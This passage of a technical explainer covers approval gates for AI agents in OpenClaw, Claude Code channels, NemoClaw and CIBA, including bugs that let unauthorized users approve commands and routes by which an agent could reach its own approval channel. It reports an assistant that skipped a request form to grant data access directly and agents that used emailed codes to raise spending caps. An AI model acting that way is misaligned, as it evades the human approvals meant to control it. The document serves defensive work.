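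The same kind of fault came back by another route. Miggo's *GHSA hw9r h9mr 4jff* describes a client with limited scopes sending a message into a conversation whose replies went to an outside chat app. The gateway could treat the message as though it had come from that app. The February fix covered commands from the gateway's own clients, so it presumably did not apply to a message the gateway attributed to an outside app.

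The second fault also opened some administrative commands, including changes to plugins and to the gateway's configuration. Tom might have been able to relax the approval policy itself instead of answering prompts one at a time. The developers fixed this fault in version 2026.5.18. Neither fault gave new powers to anyone using the shared token on the web interface for programs.

### The typed command on Discord

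The gateway has to check a Discord account against the list of approvers, but in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.3.24, the typed `/approve` command skipped this check. According to OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-41303, a Discord user who could give the agent commands could also approve pending ones, even if the operator had not listed them as an approver. Version 2026.3.28 fixed the flaw.

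The advisory concerns only the typed command, so the buttons presumably enforced the approver list. An operator who tested the list by pressing the button from an unlisted colleague's account would have seen the gateway reject the approval, and might reasonably have concluded that the list worked.

The February fix could not have helped here because it compared scopes, which belong to gateway logins. A member of a Discord server has no gateway login and reaches the gateway through Discord, so his right to approve depends entirely on the list.

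### Slack users who could approve the wrong kind of action

In the third case, the gateway checked the wrong list of approvers. Before version 2026.5.12, when someone on Slack answered a request from a plugin, the gateway checked them against the list of approvers for commands. OffSeq's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* rates the flaw as moderate and says its effect depends on how the operator has set up the lists.

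The flaw would have made no difference to an operator who had put the same people on both lists. But another operator might want a technician to approve shell commands and an accountant to decide whether a payment plugin may send money. With this flaw, the technician could have approved the payment too.

This is the mildest of the flaws because only someone the operator already trusted to approve shell commands could exploit it, and a shell command can do a great deal of damage. It is harder to notice, though, because the accountant would have seen that an approver had authorized the payment and might not have realized it was the wrong one.

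### One decision, several routes

In each case, people could reach the same kind of decision by more than one route, and at least one route lacked the right check.

| Route to the decision | What the gateway checked before | What it checks now | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the approval function | Permission to approve | Permission to approve | Not affected |
| `/approve` in the gateway's web chat | Permission to send messages | Permission to approve, or administrator | 2026.2.2 |
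| `/approve` from a gateway client, in a conversation linked to an outside chat app | Permission to send messages | Permission to approve, or administrator | 2026.5.18 |
| `/approve` typed on Discord | Permission to give commands | Discord's approver list | 2026.3.28 |
| Plugin approval on Slack | Approver list for commands | Approver list for plugins | 2026.5.12 |

A single check at the point where the gateway records the decision would cover every route. OpenClaw had something like this for scopes, but such a check works only if the gateway still knows who is making the request by then. It would also have to handle every kind of identity, since a browser has scopes while a Discord member has an account number and perhaps a place on a list. This is probably why the developers fixed the routes one at a time.

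They have since added a hidden label to approval buttons on Discord and Telegram. The label records whether the request concerns a command or a plugin, and pressing the button can settle only that kind of request. For older buttons without a label, the gateway tries only the kinds of approval that the person is allowed to decide.

An operator can test for gaps like these by asking the agent to run something harmless that needs approval. She then uses an account that should not be able to approve it and tries every way of answering the request: the button, the typed command, and the web chat. She should repeat the test with a plugin request, and again after adding a new chat app.

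### Whether an approver list is a security boundary

OpenClaw's developers and the people who rate security flaws disagree about how much this matters. The developers treat anyone who has logged in to a gateway as a trusted operator. They describe approvals in their trust model as "guardrails for operator intent", which help people avoid mistakes but do not protect them from hostile users. They support one person per gateway, or a team whose members trust one another. They close reports without action if the reports assume hostile users on a shared gateway.

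The maintainers have a practical reason to define which reports count as vulnerabilities. In a post on how the project handles security, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reported as critical. He complains about reports that amount to "if I already have the token I can do bad things". Without a written trust model, the maintainers would have to argue about each of these from scratch.

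VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software flaws, takes the approver list more seriously. Its *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.2* rates the February flaw 7.2 out of 10, and its *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.28* rates the Discord flaw 8.7, both of which count as high. The company categorizes both flaws as "Incorrect Authorization" and says that attackers could bypass Discord's approver list. It doesn't argue the point further, but presumably its reasoning is that an operator who enters Dana as the only approver should be able to expect that nobody else can approve.

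The two sides disagree mainly about who was in danger. The developers fixed all of these flaws, and Steinberger lists "approval path mistakes" among the project's real bugs.

For one person with one agent, the developers are mostly right. If Priya works alone, every login belongs to her, and she is the only member of her Discord server who can give the agent commands, so nobody else can exploit the flaws. OpenClaw also runs commands on the host without asking for approval by default, so many solo users had no approvals to bypass.

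The exception is a program with a limited token. Priya might have a script that posts each new order to the agent, using a token that only gives it permission to write. Before the February fix, someone who took over that script could have asked the agent to run a command and then approved the command themselves. The advisory describes installations with a single operator as "typically less impacted", which allows for cases like this.

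The Discord flaw could defeat approvals even when everyone sharing the agent was honest. Suppose ten people in an office give the agent commands on Discord, and only Dana may approve its actions. Tom asks the agent to clear out old client files, forgetting that one of those clients is in the middle of a lawsuit. He takes the approval prompt for a formality and types `/approve`. Because of the flaw, his approval counts, and Dana doesn't get the chance to catch his mistake. Catching such mistakes is the limited purpose that the developers claim for approvals, and they support teams of this kind.

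If Tom is hostile, the developers' warning matters more. Even with a working approver list, he can ask the agent to use any tool that does not need approval. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can also read the conversations of every other agent on the gateway, including those of other users. An office that installed the fixes because of VulnCheck's ratings is still not safe from Tom and needs a separate gateway for him.

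The trust model is a good reason to rate these flaws lower for people who work alone and to avoid sharing a gateway with an enemy, but not to treat approver lists as optional. OpenClaw's own documentation encourages operators to rely on such limits. It tells them to treat the right to decide approvals as equivalent to the ability to run commands remotely, and to grant it deliberately. Its example of named roles for a team allows maintainers to approve but not guests. The same page calls these limits a guardrail, but an office that follows the example will expect guests to be unable to approve.

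Severity scores don't resolve the dispute. The base score doesn't depend on how many people share a gateway, so Priya's gateway gets the same score as one shared by an office of fifty. The description of the February flaw also changed. According to NVD (2026), VulnCheck first published it on 5 March as exploitable without any privileges, then corrected this the next day. Under the older version of the scoring formula, the correction lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1.

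In the same correction, VulnCheck removed the confidentiality impact from the flaw's rating. The Discord flaw's rating lists that impact as high, although both flaws let someone approve a pending command. The Discord rating seems more accurate here, because someone who can both instruct the agent and approve its commands can have it read out a private file as easily as delete one.

### The Trail of Bits audit

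In September 2026, OpenClaw announced the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, a security company. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an initiative in which OpenAI and Trail of Bits look for flaws in open-source software and help fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. The engineers use AI models to search for flaws, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that security engineers review the findings before any reach a project's maintainers. Steinberger had been getting many invalid reports, so this review was probably welcome.

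ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's announcement, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which none were critical, 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The developers included the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support release 2026.7.33.

OpenAI has an interest in OpenClaw, since it supports the project and Steinberger leads a team at OpenAI. A friendly auditor would be more likely to report too few flaws than too many, so this interest gives little reason to doubt the 24 findings, but it may matter more for the ratings. If the auditors accepted the project's trust model, they would probably have given a lower rating than VulnCheck would to a flaw that lets one teammate exceed his role. ClawBeat does not describe the individual flaws, so outsiders can't tell from the summary whether this happened or whether any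 flaw involved `/approve`.

The approval flaws fit the auditors' general finding that permissions did not always carry over when one request led to several steps. When Tom's message arrived in February, the gateway had the information that he lacked permission, but it had lost that information by the time the internal client asked for the approval. The aiAuthZ server avoids this mistake by looking up the original sender before each tool call.

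They also found problems where the software had several internal names for the same thing, because a rule attached to one name may not apply when a request uses another. In other cases, the gateway correctly checked one resource or action but then used a different one.

The auditors also concluded that the gateway should recheck a user's permissions while a task is running, so that withdrawing them takes effect at once. An agent may work on a task for hours, so if the gateway checks Tom's permissions only at the start, Priya could dismiss him at noon and his agent may still be using his old permissions in the afternoon.

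OpenClaw's current rules for teams with named roles partly achieve this. When an administrator assigns someone a different role, the gateway immediately closes that person's connections. If an operator changes the permissions on someone's login, the gateway also revokes any work that person has delegated, and restoring the permissions later does not revive it. The rules are less clear about a task the gateway has already accepted, which keeps its "normal completion and cancellation lifecycle". An administrator who removes someone in a hurry should probably stop their running tasks as well.

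Approvals have a smaller version of the same problem, because a prompt can wait for half an hour. If Priya takes Tom off the approver list at 2:10, he may still have a prompt from 2:00 on his phone. The gateway therefore has to check the list when his answer arrives, not only when it sends the prompt.

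## Claude Code channels: permission prompts sent to a chat app

Claude Code normally runs in a terminal, and whoever is at the keyboard answers its permission prompts, so a prompt can hold up a long task while the user is away. Anthropic therefore lets people write to a running session from Telegram, Discord or iMessage through what it calls channels. Some channels can also relay the permission prompts, in which case Claude Code and the channel together act as an agent gateway.

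A channel is a small server that uses the Model Context Protocol and runs on the same machine as Claude Code. It can be one-way, only bringing in information such as alerts from a monitoring system, or two-way, so that Claude can also reply. The Telegram and Discord plugins fetch new messages from the chat service, so the user doesn't have to open a port or publish a web address, and an internet scan like the ones that found OpenClaw's panels would not find the plugins. But anyone on Telegram can write to a bot, so the plugin has to filter messages by sender.

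Channels are still a research preview, and their commands and protocol may change, according to Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels*. Anthropic added the relaying of permission prompts in March 2026 (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.81*). On 4 May it opened channels to people who log in with an API key from its developer console (claudekit, *Claude Code 2.1.128*, 2026). Versions 2.1.211 and 2.1.234 then changed what a relayed prompt contains. Version 2.1.234 was out by 18 August, going by the date of the next release in Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.235* (2026).

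### One list for chatting and approving

A channel relays permission prompts only if its developer has declared that it can and the user names the channel when starting the session. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, channels don't work until an owner of the organization turns them on. Individual plans don't require this step.

Relaying permission prompts is optional because many channels cannot reliably identify the sender. A channel for monitoring alerts may accept text from any program that can reach its port. That text could contain instructions for Claude, which is already a risk, and relaying would also let the same program approve the resulting commands. Anthropic therefore tells developers to declare the ability to relay prompts only if their channel authenticates the sender.

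Once relaying is on, everyone on the channel's allow-list can approve. If Priya admits Tom so he can ask Claude about the shop's code, Tom can also approve Claude's commands, including ones he requested. Anthropic discloses this and advises users to admit only people they trust with that authority.

OpenClaw has a separate list of approvers on Discord, but the typed `/approve` command didn't check it until March. Claude Code has no such list, so it can't have that fault, and its simpler design is probably better for one person with one agent. The design doesn't suit an office where several people chat but only Dana should approve. A developer could support that arrangement by having the channel's own code check a list of approvers when it recognizes an approval, before passing it to Claude Code.

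Users also have to trust the channel plugin. Claude Code receives only the plugin's report of Priya's reply, so a malicious plugin could report an approval that nobody gave. This is presumably one reason Anthropic keeps a list of plugins that may register as channels. Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code also sends permission requests only to servers it has registered as channels for the session. These controls help, but a malicious plugin already runs on the user's machine and may not need Claude's tools to do damage.

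### Pairing a chat account

Suppose that Priya wants to reach Claude Code from Telegram.

1. She creates a bot on Telegram, which gives her a token for it. She stores the token on her machine and starts Claude Code with the Telegram channel named.
2. She sends the bot any message from her phone. The bot replies with a pairing code.
3. She types the code into her Claude Code session, and the plugin adds her Telegram account to its allow-list of people.
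4. She switches the plugin from pairing to allow-list mode. It now silently drops messages from everyone else, so strangers who find the bot no longer get a code.

The code links the Telegram account's holder to the person at the terminal. A stranger can get a code during steps 2 and 3, but can't use it unless someone types it into Priya's session. Pairing is also available on iMessage, where codes expire after an hour, according to Anthropic's *iMessage*.

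He might try to get Claude to accept his pairing, but the plugin drops his messages, so he would need another way to get text in front of Claude, such as a document. Anthropic's instructions for the Discord plugin, which Claude Marketplaces' *Access* (2026) reproduces, tell Claude to refuse any request to change the list if it comes through a chat, and to send the user to the terminal instead.

Anthropic describes as absolute the iMessage rule that only someone at the terminal can change who has access. On Discord, at least part of the rule depends on the model following an instruction. The allow-list is an ordinary file, which the plugin rereads after changes. If hidden text led Claude to edit the file directly, the remaining protection would presumably be the permission prompt for the edit, which Priya might get on her phone in the middle of a conversation. The iMessage plugin has a stricter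 setting for unattended use that fixes the access rules at startup.

### One relayed approval

Priya leaves Claude Code working on the server and goes to see a supplier. Claude then needs her permission to delete some old log files.

1. A permission prompt opens in the terminal, and the session waits. Claude Code also generates an ID, say `kmvtq`, and sends it to the Telegram plugin with the tool's name, a description of the action and a preview of the tool's arguments.
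2. The plugin turns this into a Telegram message that tells Priya how to answer.
3. She replies `yes kmvtq`.
4. The plugin checks that the reply comes from an account on its allow-list. If it doesn't, the plugin drops it.
5. The plugin recognizes the form of the reply and reports an approval for `kmvtq` to Claude Code. It does not pass the reply to the model.
6. Claude Code finds an open request with that ID, closes the prompt in the terminal and runs the command.

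The sample code in Anthropic's *Channels reference* checks the sender before it looks for an approval. If a developer changed the code to accept approvals before checking the sender, a stranger who knew or guessed the request ID could approve a command.

The ID is five lowercase letters, excluding l, which is easy to misread as a 1. This gives 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possible IDs. The ID's main purpose is to match an answer to its prompt. If two prompts were open and Priya replied only "yes", her reply wouldn't show which one she meant to allow. The plugin treats a bare "yes" as ordinary chat and passes it to Claude, and the prompt stays open.

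In a session with 100 prompts, the chance that any two share an ID is about 1 in 2,000. If two do, Anthropic says Claude Code ignores every chat answer with that ID, because an answer meant for the earlier prompt could otherwise approve the later one. The user then has to answer at the terminal.

The terminal prompt keeps working while the request is open in the chat, and the first answer counts, as on OpenClaw. If Tom refuses the deletion at the terminal before Priya replies, his refusal stands. Her "yes" then matches no open request and does nothing, and Claude Code doesn't send her an error. If her "yes" arrives first, the command runs, even if Tom was about to refuse.

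Each reply to a permission prompt covers a single tool call. There is no equivalent of OpenClaw's `allow-always`, so a hurried tap on a phone can't create a standing approval.

Claude Code relays permission prompts for actions like shell commands and file changes to the chat app, but prompts about whether to trust a project's folder or connect to a new tool server appear only in the terminal. This makes sense, since those decisions affect everything that follows. Claude can list files without prompting the user at all, and in auto mode, a classifier decides in place of the user.

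### What the approver can read

A person on a phone has less information than a person at the terminal, and had much less until the summer. In May, the preview of a tool's arguments stopped after 200 characters. If a long command began harmlessly and did something destructive at character 250, Priya would have seen only the harmless part.

Version 2.1.211 raised the limit to 3,500 characters for each argument. If an argument is longer, the approver sees its beginning and end, with a note of how many characters are missing. The missing part can still hide something, so it is sensible to refuse a prompt that contains this note, or to read the command at the terminal.

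The same version neutralizes characters that can make a command look different to Priya from what the shell would run. Some of these are invisible, and some make part of a line display in reverse order.

Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code also masks API keys and similar credentials before the prompt is sent to the chat app. It recognizes them by their usual prefixes, so it misses secrets without one, as well as private keys that run over several lines. It never masks text that contains shell syntax, a file path or a web address, which guards against hiding part of a command.

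None of this helps if the message leaves out the command, and each channel controls what its messages show. In May, Anthropic's sample code for developers displayed the tool's name and the description, but not the arguments. Claude normally writes the description for a shell command, so a developer who copied the sample would be asking people to approve Claude's summary of the command. If Claude has misunderstood the task, its summary may well contain the same misunderstanding, and if a planted document has misled it, the summary could be false. The approver needs to read the full arguments, even though they make the message uglier.

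### How a gateway learns who sent a chat message

A chat message usually includes several pieces of information about its sender, some easier to fake than others. The display name is the easiest, because anyone on Telegram can call themselves Priya and copy her photo. A username is somewhat more reliable, but if its owner gives it up, someone else may take it.

The platform also gives each account an ID that its user can't choose. Anthropic's Telegram and Discord plugins store this ID, so a stranger who copies Priya's name and picture still has the wrong ID. OpenClaw's allow-list for Telegram direct messages also uses sender IDs. OpenClaw has an open mode too, which lets in anyone who finds the bot or guesses its name.

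On iMessage, the allow-list contains phone numbers and Apple account email addresses. These are harder to copy than a name, but a phone company can reassign an abandoned number to a new customer, so an operator should remove a former colleague's number even if she still trusts him.

#### The sender and the room

A message in a group chat carries one ID for the sender and another for the room. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's ID. If Priya's channel checked only the room's ID, any member of the shop's group chat could write to Claude and, if permission relaying was on, approve its commands.

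This mistake is easy to miss in testing because the two IDs, which differ in groups, are the same in a Telegram direct message. A developer who tests the bot only by direct message from her own account will see it accept her messages and reject those from strangers.

DuckAgent, another agent reachable through chat apps, supports both kinds of list. DuckAgent's *Access And Approvals* describes a group mode in which only listed rooms may send messages to the agent. Other groups can require people to mention the bot by name. The developers warn that this requirement reduces noise but is not a security boundary by itself. It filters out messages that weren't meant for the agent, but an intruder in the room can still type the bot's name.

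The Discord plugin for Claude Code also has a setting that requires a mention in a group, and a separate allow-list of people for each group. An operator who adds a group should fill in that list and test it from an account that isn't on it.

DuckAgent separates the right to approve from the right to send messages. If the user sends an ordinary message while an approval is pending, DuckAgent refuses the pending action before it reads the message, whereas Claude Code would leave the prompt open. DuckAgent's rule prevents someone from accidentally approving an old request forgotten in the chat. But if Dana asks "Which client is this?", DuckAgent treats her question as a refusal, and the agent has to ask again.

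#### Signatures on webhooks

Anthropic's Telegram plugin fetches messages over an encrypted connection, which confirms that they come from Telegram. Many other gateways instead receive each message or button press through a webhook, a request that the platform sends to the gateway's web address. Anyone who discovers the address can also send a request there, and could falsely report that Dana's account has pressed "approve". The request would contain the correct account ID, and the impostor would not need an account on the platform.

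To protect against forged messages, the platform usually signs each request with a secret it shares with the gateway, much as users' clients sign messages in aiAuthZ. Someone without the secret can't produce a valid signature.

He may still be able to copy a real signed message, for example from the log of a proxy that recorded it. If Priya once told her agent to pay a supplier, sending a copy of that message could make the agent pay again. A gateway can prevent this as aiAuthZ does, by refusing requests that are too old or that reuse a nonce.

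An AI agent library for BoxLang, a programming language, uses all of these checks. According to Ortus' *Gateways*, the library's web gateway requires a signature on every incoming request that changes something. In Ortus' example, a request may be at most 300 seconds old and an approval stays open for 15 minutes. Like OpenClaw and Claude Code, the gateway accepts only the first answer to each prompt.

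The signature proves that the request came from a program with the secret. If an office's own web page collects decisions and signs them for everybody, the BoxLang gateway has to rely on the page to identify who clicked, so the page needs its own login.

Chat SDK, a library for building chat bots, relies on the platform's signature to identify the person. Chat SDK's *Approvals* says that the user ID attached to a click belongs to the person who clicked. By default, though, anyone who can see the approval message can decide. A visitor to the room could approve a release of the company's software, and the record would correctly name him as the approver. If the developer supplies a list of approvers' IDs, the bot answers other people's clicks with a notice and keeps waiting. Chat SDK recommends such a list for anything consequential.

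Anthropic's sample channel has no trustworthy platform in between to identify the sender. For local testing, it accepts any request whose header names the sender as "dev", and any program that can reach the port can write that header. A comment in the code says that a real chat bridge should check the platform's user ID instead, but sample code tends to end up in real use.

### Stolen accounts, unlocked phones and the chat provider

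All these checks establish which account sent a message. If Priya leaves her phone unlocked on a café table, whoever picks it up can send messages from her account, and the platform will sign or deliver them just as it does hers. That person can ask Claude to do something, wait for the permission prompt, and approve it using the ID shown in the chat.

An attacker without the user's phone may still be able to sign in to her chat account on another device if he learns her password or tricks her into reading out a login code. On iMessage, messages the user sends herself reach Claude without any pairing, from any device signed in to her Apple account, so someone using an old tablet at her home may be able to approve commands on her work machine.

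The damage is limited because the channel works only while a session is open and each approval covers one action, although one shell command can do a lot. Somebody at the terminal would see the thief's messages arrive and could stop the session, but might not learn what the thief had found out because, according to Anthropic, the terminal doesn't show the text of Claude's replies. Priya can also reduce the risk beforehand with a screen lock and a second login step on her chat account, or by using a channel that doesn't relay permission prompts. Stronger schemes require the person holding the phone to prove their identity again for each approval.

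Priya also has to trust the chat provider, because Claude Code relies on Telegram or Discord to identify the account that sent a message. A dishonest employee there, or an intruder in the company's systems, could in principle send an approval in her name. A webhook signature would not expose the forgery, because the provider holds the signing secret. Such an attack on an ordinary web shop is unlikely, and the owner probably trusts the same company with more sensitive conversations. The risk matters more if the agent can move large sums of money or change many customers' systems.

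The provider may be able to read the prompts as well, along with any file names, commands and unmasked secrets in them. An organization that wouldn't post its server commands in a Telegram chat should consider carefully whether to relay prompts there. An outage is less serious, because if Telegram stops working, the prompt stays open in the terminal and the command waits until somebody answers the prompt there.

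## Approvals taken out of the chat: NemoClaw's terminal and OpenID's phone prompt

If an approval travels through a chat app, anyone who controls the chat account can give it. An out-of-band approval goes through a channel separate from the chat. NVIDIA's NemoClaw collects approvals in a terminal program on the computer that hosts the agent. A standard from the OpenID Foundation, which writes specifications for logging in, collects them on a person's enrolled phone. In both designs, a thief who takes over Priya's Telegram account can still instruct the agent but can't approve anything from the chat.

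### NemoClaw: chat on Telegram, approve in a terminal

NemoClaw runs an agent such as OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Its OpenShell component blocks every outgoing connection that the sandbox's policy does not allow. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026) describes a setup in which people chat with the agent and send it tasks over Telegram, while the operator approves or denies blocked connections in a separate program, `openshell term`.

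Say Priya has moved her shop's agent into NemoClaw, and Tom asks it on Telegram to send the week's orders to a new courier. Going by NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The agent tries to connect to the courier's server, which is not in the policy. OpenShell blocks the connection.
2. The terminal program lists the attempt as a pending rule. Priya sees the server's name and port, the program that tried to connect and, if OpenShell can read them, the type of web request and its path.
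3. She selects the rule, reads the details and presses `a` to approve it or `x` to reject it.
4. If she approves, OpenShell adds the courier's server to the running policy, and the agent can try again.

Tom can type "approve" on Telegram as often as he likes, but his message only goes to the agent, which can't operate the terminal.

The details listed for Priya don't include Tom's name or the data the agent wants to send, so she can't tell from them whether the order list includes every customer's home address. The prompt also covers only network connections. If Tom asks the agent to delete old orders from its own working folder, the agent doesn't need a new connection, so nothing appears in this terminal.

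#### How long an approval lasts

NVIDIA's descriptions of how long an approval lasts have changed. *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (April 2026) describes an exception for the current session. *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (June 2026) says that approvals remain in effect after the sandbox restarts.

The current documentation is consistent with the June page. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, an approval lasts until the operator destroys the sandbox and creates a new one through the setup process. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* explains that rebuilding or cloning a sandbox keeps the current policy. If Priya restarts or rebuilds the sandbox to withdraw her approval, the agent can still reach the courier. If she clones it for a second shop, the new agent can reach the courier too.

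The approval covers a destination, so the agent can use it for more than this week's orders. If OpenShell can inspect the traffic, it can draft a rule that allows only one type of request to one path. Otherwise the rule lets the agent send anything to that server. NVIDIA warns in particular against approving a broad domain that hosts arbitrary content, because the agent could then fetch anything from it.

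NemoClaw's Personal setting rarely triggers approval prompts because it lets every program in the sandbox open connections on ports 80 and 443, which carry nearly all web traffic. NVIDIA says that under this setting an agent can send workspace data to any service without a prompt, and recommends it only for trusted personal work. An operator who chose it for convenience might take the lack of prompts in the terminal as a sign that the agent had acted safely.

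#### Who can open the terminal

The approver needs access to the host and a login to the OpenShell gateway, the server behind the terminal program. She can connect to a remote host over SSH. According to NVIDIA's *Gateway Authentication*, self-hosted gateways normally require a client certificate, a file used with a matching private key to prove that the program may connect. OpenShell keeps the certificate and key in the user's home folder. An operator can use a company login instead, with separate roles for administrators and ordinary users.

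If Priya is the only user, the certificate is enough. In an office, people who share an account on the host also share its certificate, which has the same drawback as a shared password. Company logins solve this, but the office should check which role can approve connections before giving everybody the ordinary role.

Another mode has no encryption or certificate check and is meant for gateways that people reach through a trusted tunnel or proxy. An operator who uses it has to make sure the tunnel or proxy does the checking.

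#### An agent that drafts its own rule

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature in which the agent reads why a connection was refused, drafts a narrow rule to allow it, and submits the rule with an explanation. A developer approves or rejects the draft from outside the sandbox. NVIDIA tells developers to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation only as supporting context. Similarly, an approver on Claude Code should read the command and not just Claude's summary.

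If the developer rejects the draft, she can give a reason, such as "only the documentation folder", and the agent can try again with a narrower rule. The feature is off by default.

NVIDIA (2026) claims that even an agent following planted instructions cannot relax its own policy. The design makes this plausible, but NVIDIA is the vendor, and its claim doesn't cover an agent that persuades Priya to relax the policy.

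### CIBA: approval on an enrolled phone

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way for a service to ask for someone's consent on a different device from the one where the request began. The standard was not designed for AI agents, and its examples include a bank teller who needs to identify a customer and a shopper who uses a smartphone to authorize a payment at a till.

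CIBA relies on an identity provider, a service that logs people in on behalf of other programs. Many offices already have one. Suppose Tom asks the office agent to pay a supplier, and payments need Dana's approval:

1. The agent's service proves its own identity to the provider and asks for Dana's consent. It has to identify her in exactly one way, for example by her email address.
2. The provider immediately returns a request ID and an expiry time. The ID is long and random, so nobody can guess it.
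3. The provider contacts Dana on her enrolled phone, which shows her the request.
4. Dana proves her identity to the provider and approves or denies the request.
5. If she approves, the service receives an access token. Depending on how the operator has registered it, the service keeps asking the provider for the result, waits for a notification, or has the token delivered to it. If she denies the request or doesn't answer in time, it gets an error instead.
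6. The service presents the token to the payment system, which makes the payment.

The protection depends on the last step, which CIBA doesn't cover. The payment system has to refuse any payment that lacks a suitable token. If the agent also has the password to the office's bank account, it can pay the supplier without Dana's approval.

In a chat, a gateway decides whether a piece of text counts as approval. With CIBA, the payment system checks a token that only the identity provider can issue, so neither Tom nor the agent can produce one by writing the right words. The service can exchange each request ID for a token only once, although the token may remain valid for a while.

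#### Proving that Dana is holding the phone

The provider has to authenticate Dana, but CIBA lets it choose how. If it accepts a tap on an unlocked phone, a thief can approve the payment just as he could in a chat. It could instead ask for a passkey, a private key that the phone or a password manager stores for one website or service. The phone uses the passkey to sign a fresh challenge after Dana unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint, face or PIN.

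A passkey also protects against fake login pages, because the phone won't use it for a different site. Using the passkey doesn't show that Dana has read the request, and someone who knows her phone's PIN may be able to use it too.

Phone enrolment needs as much care as the prompt. An intruder who persuades the help desk that Dana has a new phone can enrol his own and receive her prompts. The office's procedure for lost phones carries the same risk.

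#### Telling Dana what she is approving

A CIBA request can include a binding message, a short text that appears both where the request began and on the phone. It might be a random code such as `W4SCT`. If Tom's screen and Dana's phone show the same code, she knows the prompt belongs to Tom's request, not another that arrived at the same moment.

The binding message is a poor place to describe a payment. Auth0, an identity provider that supports CIBA, limits it to 64 characters and doesn't allow dollar signs, according to its *User Authorization with CIBA*.

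Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that the internet standard RFC 9396 defines, can carry the details instead. An ordinary OAuth scope might say only "make payments". With the extension, the agent's service can describe one payment in a field called `authorization_details`:

```
[{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "payee": "Hartmann Paper",
  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "invoice": "2026-0917"
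}]
```

Dana's phone can then show her a request to pay Hartmann Paper 4,800 euros. If she agrees, Auth0 returns the details along with the token. Auth0 checks only that the `type` is one the payment system accepts. The payment system has to check the rest, including that the payment it is about to make is the one Dana saw.

The agent's service supplies the details. If the developer lets the model write them, the model could misdescribe the payment, so the service should fill in the fields from the payment order. The phone app also has to display every detail. Auth0 provides a function that picks out details of one type, but warns developers to show the user everything. An app that displayed only payments could hide a second item that changes the supplier's bank account.

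#### Use with AI agents

Auth0 now recommends CIBA for agents that work in the background. Its *Asynchronous Authorization* gives the examples of an agent that needs approval to buy a flight and another that needs approval to release new software. The person who starts the task and the person who approves it can be different people, as with Tom and Dana.

A tutorial by Auth0 (2025) uses LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, to build an agent for a fictional zoo. When staff want to start an emergency protocol, the agent's service asks a coordinator for approval, and the coordinator answers a push notification on a second device. The tutorial shows that developers can fit the parts together, but not how well the arrangement works when a real coordinator gets thirty requests in a day.

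Auth0 requires the person to answer every CIBA request, even if they have approved something similar before. Like Claude Code's channels, it has no standing approvals, so Dana has to answer more prompts.

### Keeping the agent away from the approval channel

An approval on a separate channel is useful only if the agent can't use that channel. A helpful agent with access to it can cause the same trouble as a hostile one.

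In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and tried within seconds to grant the access directly. Nobody had told it to do this or planted any instructions. If it had been able to reach an approval page, it might well have tried to use that too.

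*AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reported in November that researchers had found AI agents using emailed approval codes to raise cryptocurrency spending caps.

Auth0 can send CIBA approval requests by email, with a link that the person opens in a browser, if the operator turns this option on. Auth0 prefers push notifications because email is more vulnerable to phishing. Reading email is also among the first jobs people give an agent. If the office's agent handles Dana's inbox and browser, it may be able to receive the approval request and answer it.

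Other channels can also turn out to be less separate than they look:

- Text messages often appear on a person's computer as well as on her phone, so an agent that controls the computer may be able to read them.
- An approval page in a browser gives little protection if the agent controls the same browser while Dana is signed in.
- NemoClaw's terminal is outside the sandbox of the agent it controls. But Priya may also have a coding assistant on the host, outside any sandbox and under her own account. It could probably use her certificate and approve connections from the command line.
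- A phone app is a good choice until someone gives the agent control of the phone.

A passkey helps with several of these, because the agent would need Dana's fingerprint, face or PIN as well as access to the screen. The operator should still check where the passkey is stored, because if it is in a password manager that the agent can unlock and operate, the agent might be able to approve its own requests.

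### Prompt flooding

A separate channel stops other people from answering a prompt, but they may still be able to send one. In prompt flooding, repeated requests wear a person down until she approves one, perhaps by mistake or just to make them stop.

The best-known case is the September 2022 breach of Uber, which did not involve AI agents. A hacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. This kept the hacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request, according to Uber's account, and the hacker then reached several internal systems, including Slack. The hacker reportedly also contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as Uber's IT staff.

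Even a careful person may wrongly approve a prompt if she gets enough of them. If Dana has a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving any one prompt, the chance that she wrongly approves at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. This assumes she is as careful with the fiftieth prompt as with the first, which is optimistic.

An agent can flood someone with approval prompts even when there is no attacker. On Auth0, a CIBA request expires after at most five minutes. If the agent's service sends a new request whenever one expires, the person gets at least twelve prompts an hour, or 96 over an eight-hour night. An intruder in the chat could cause the same flood on purpose by repeatedly asking for the payment.

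#### Number matching and its limits

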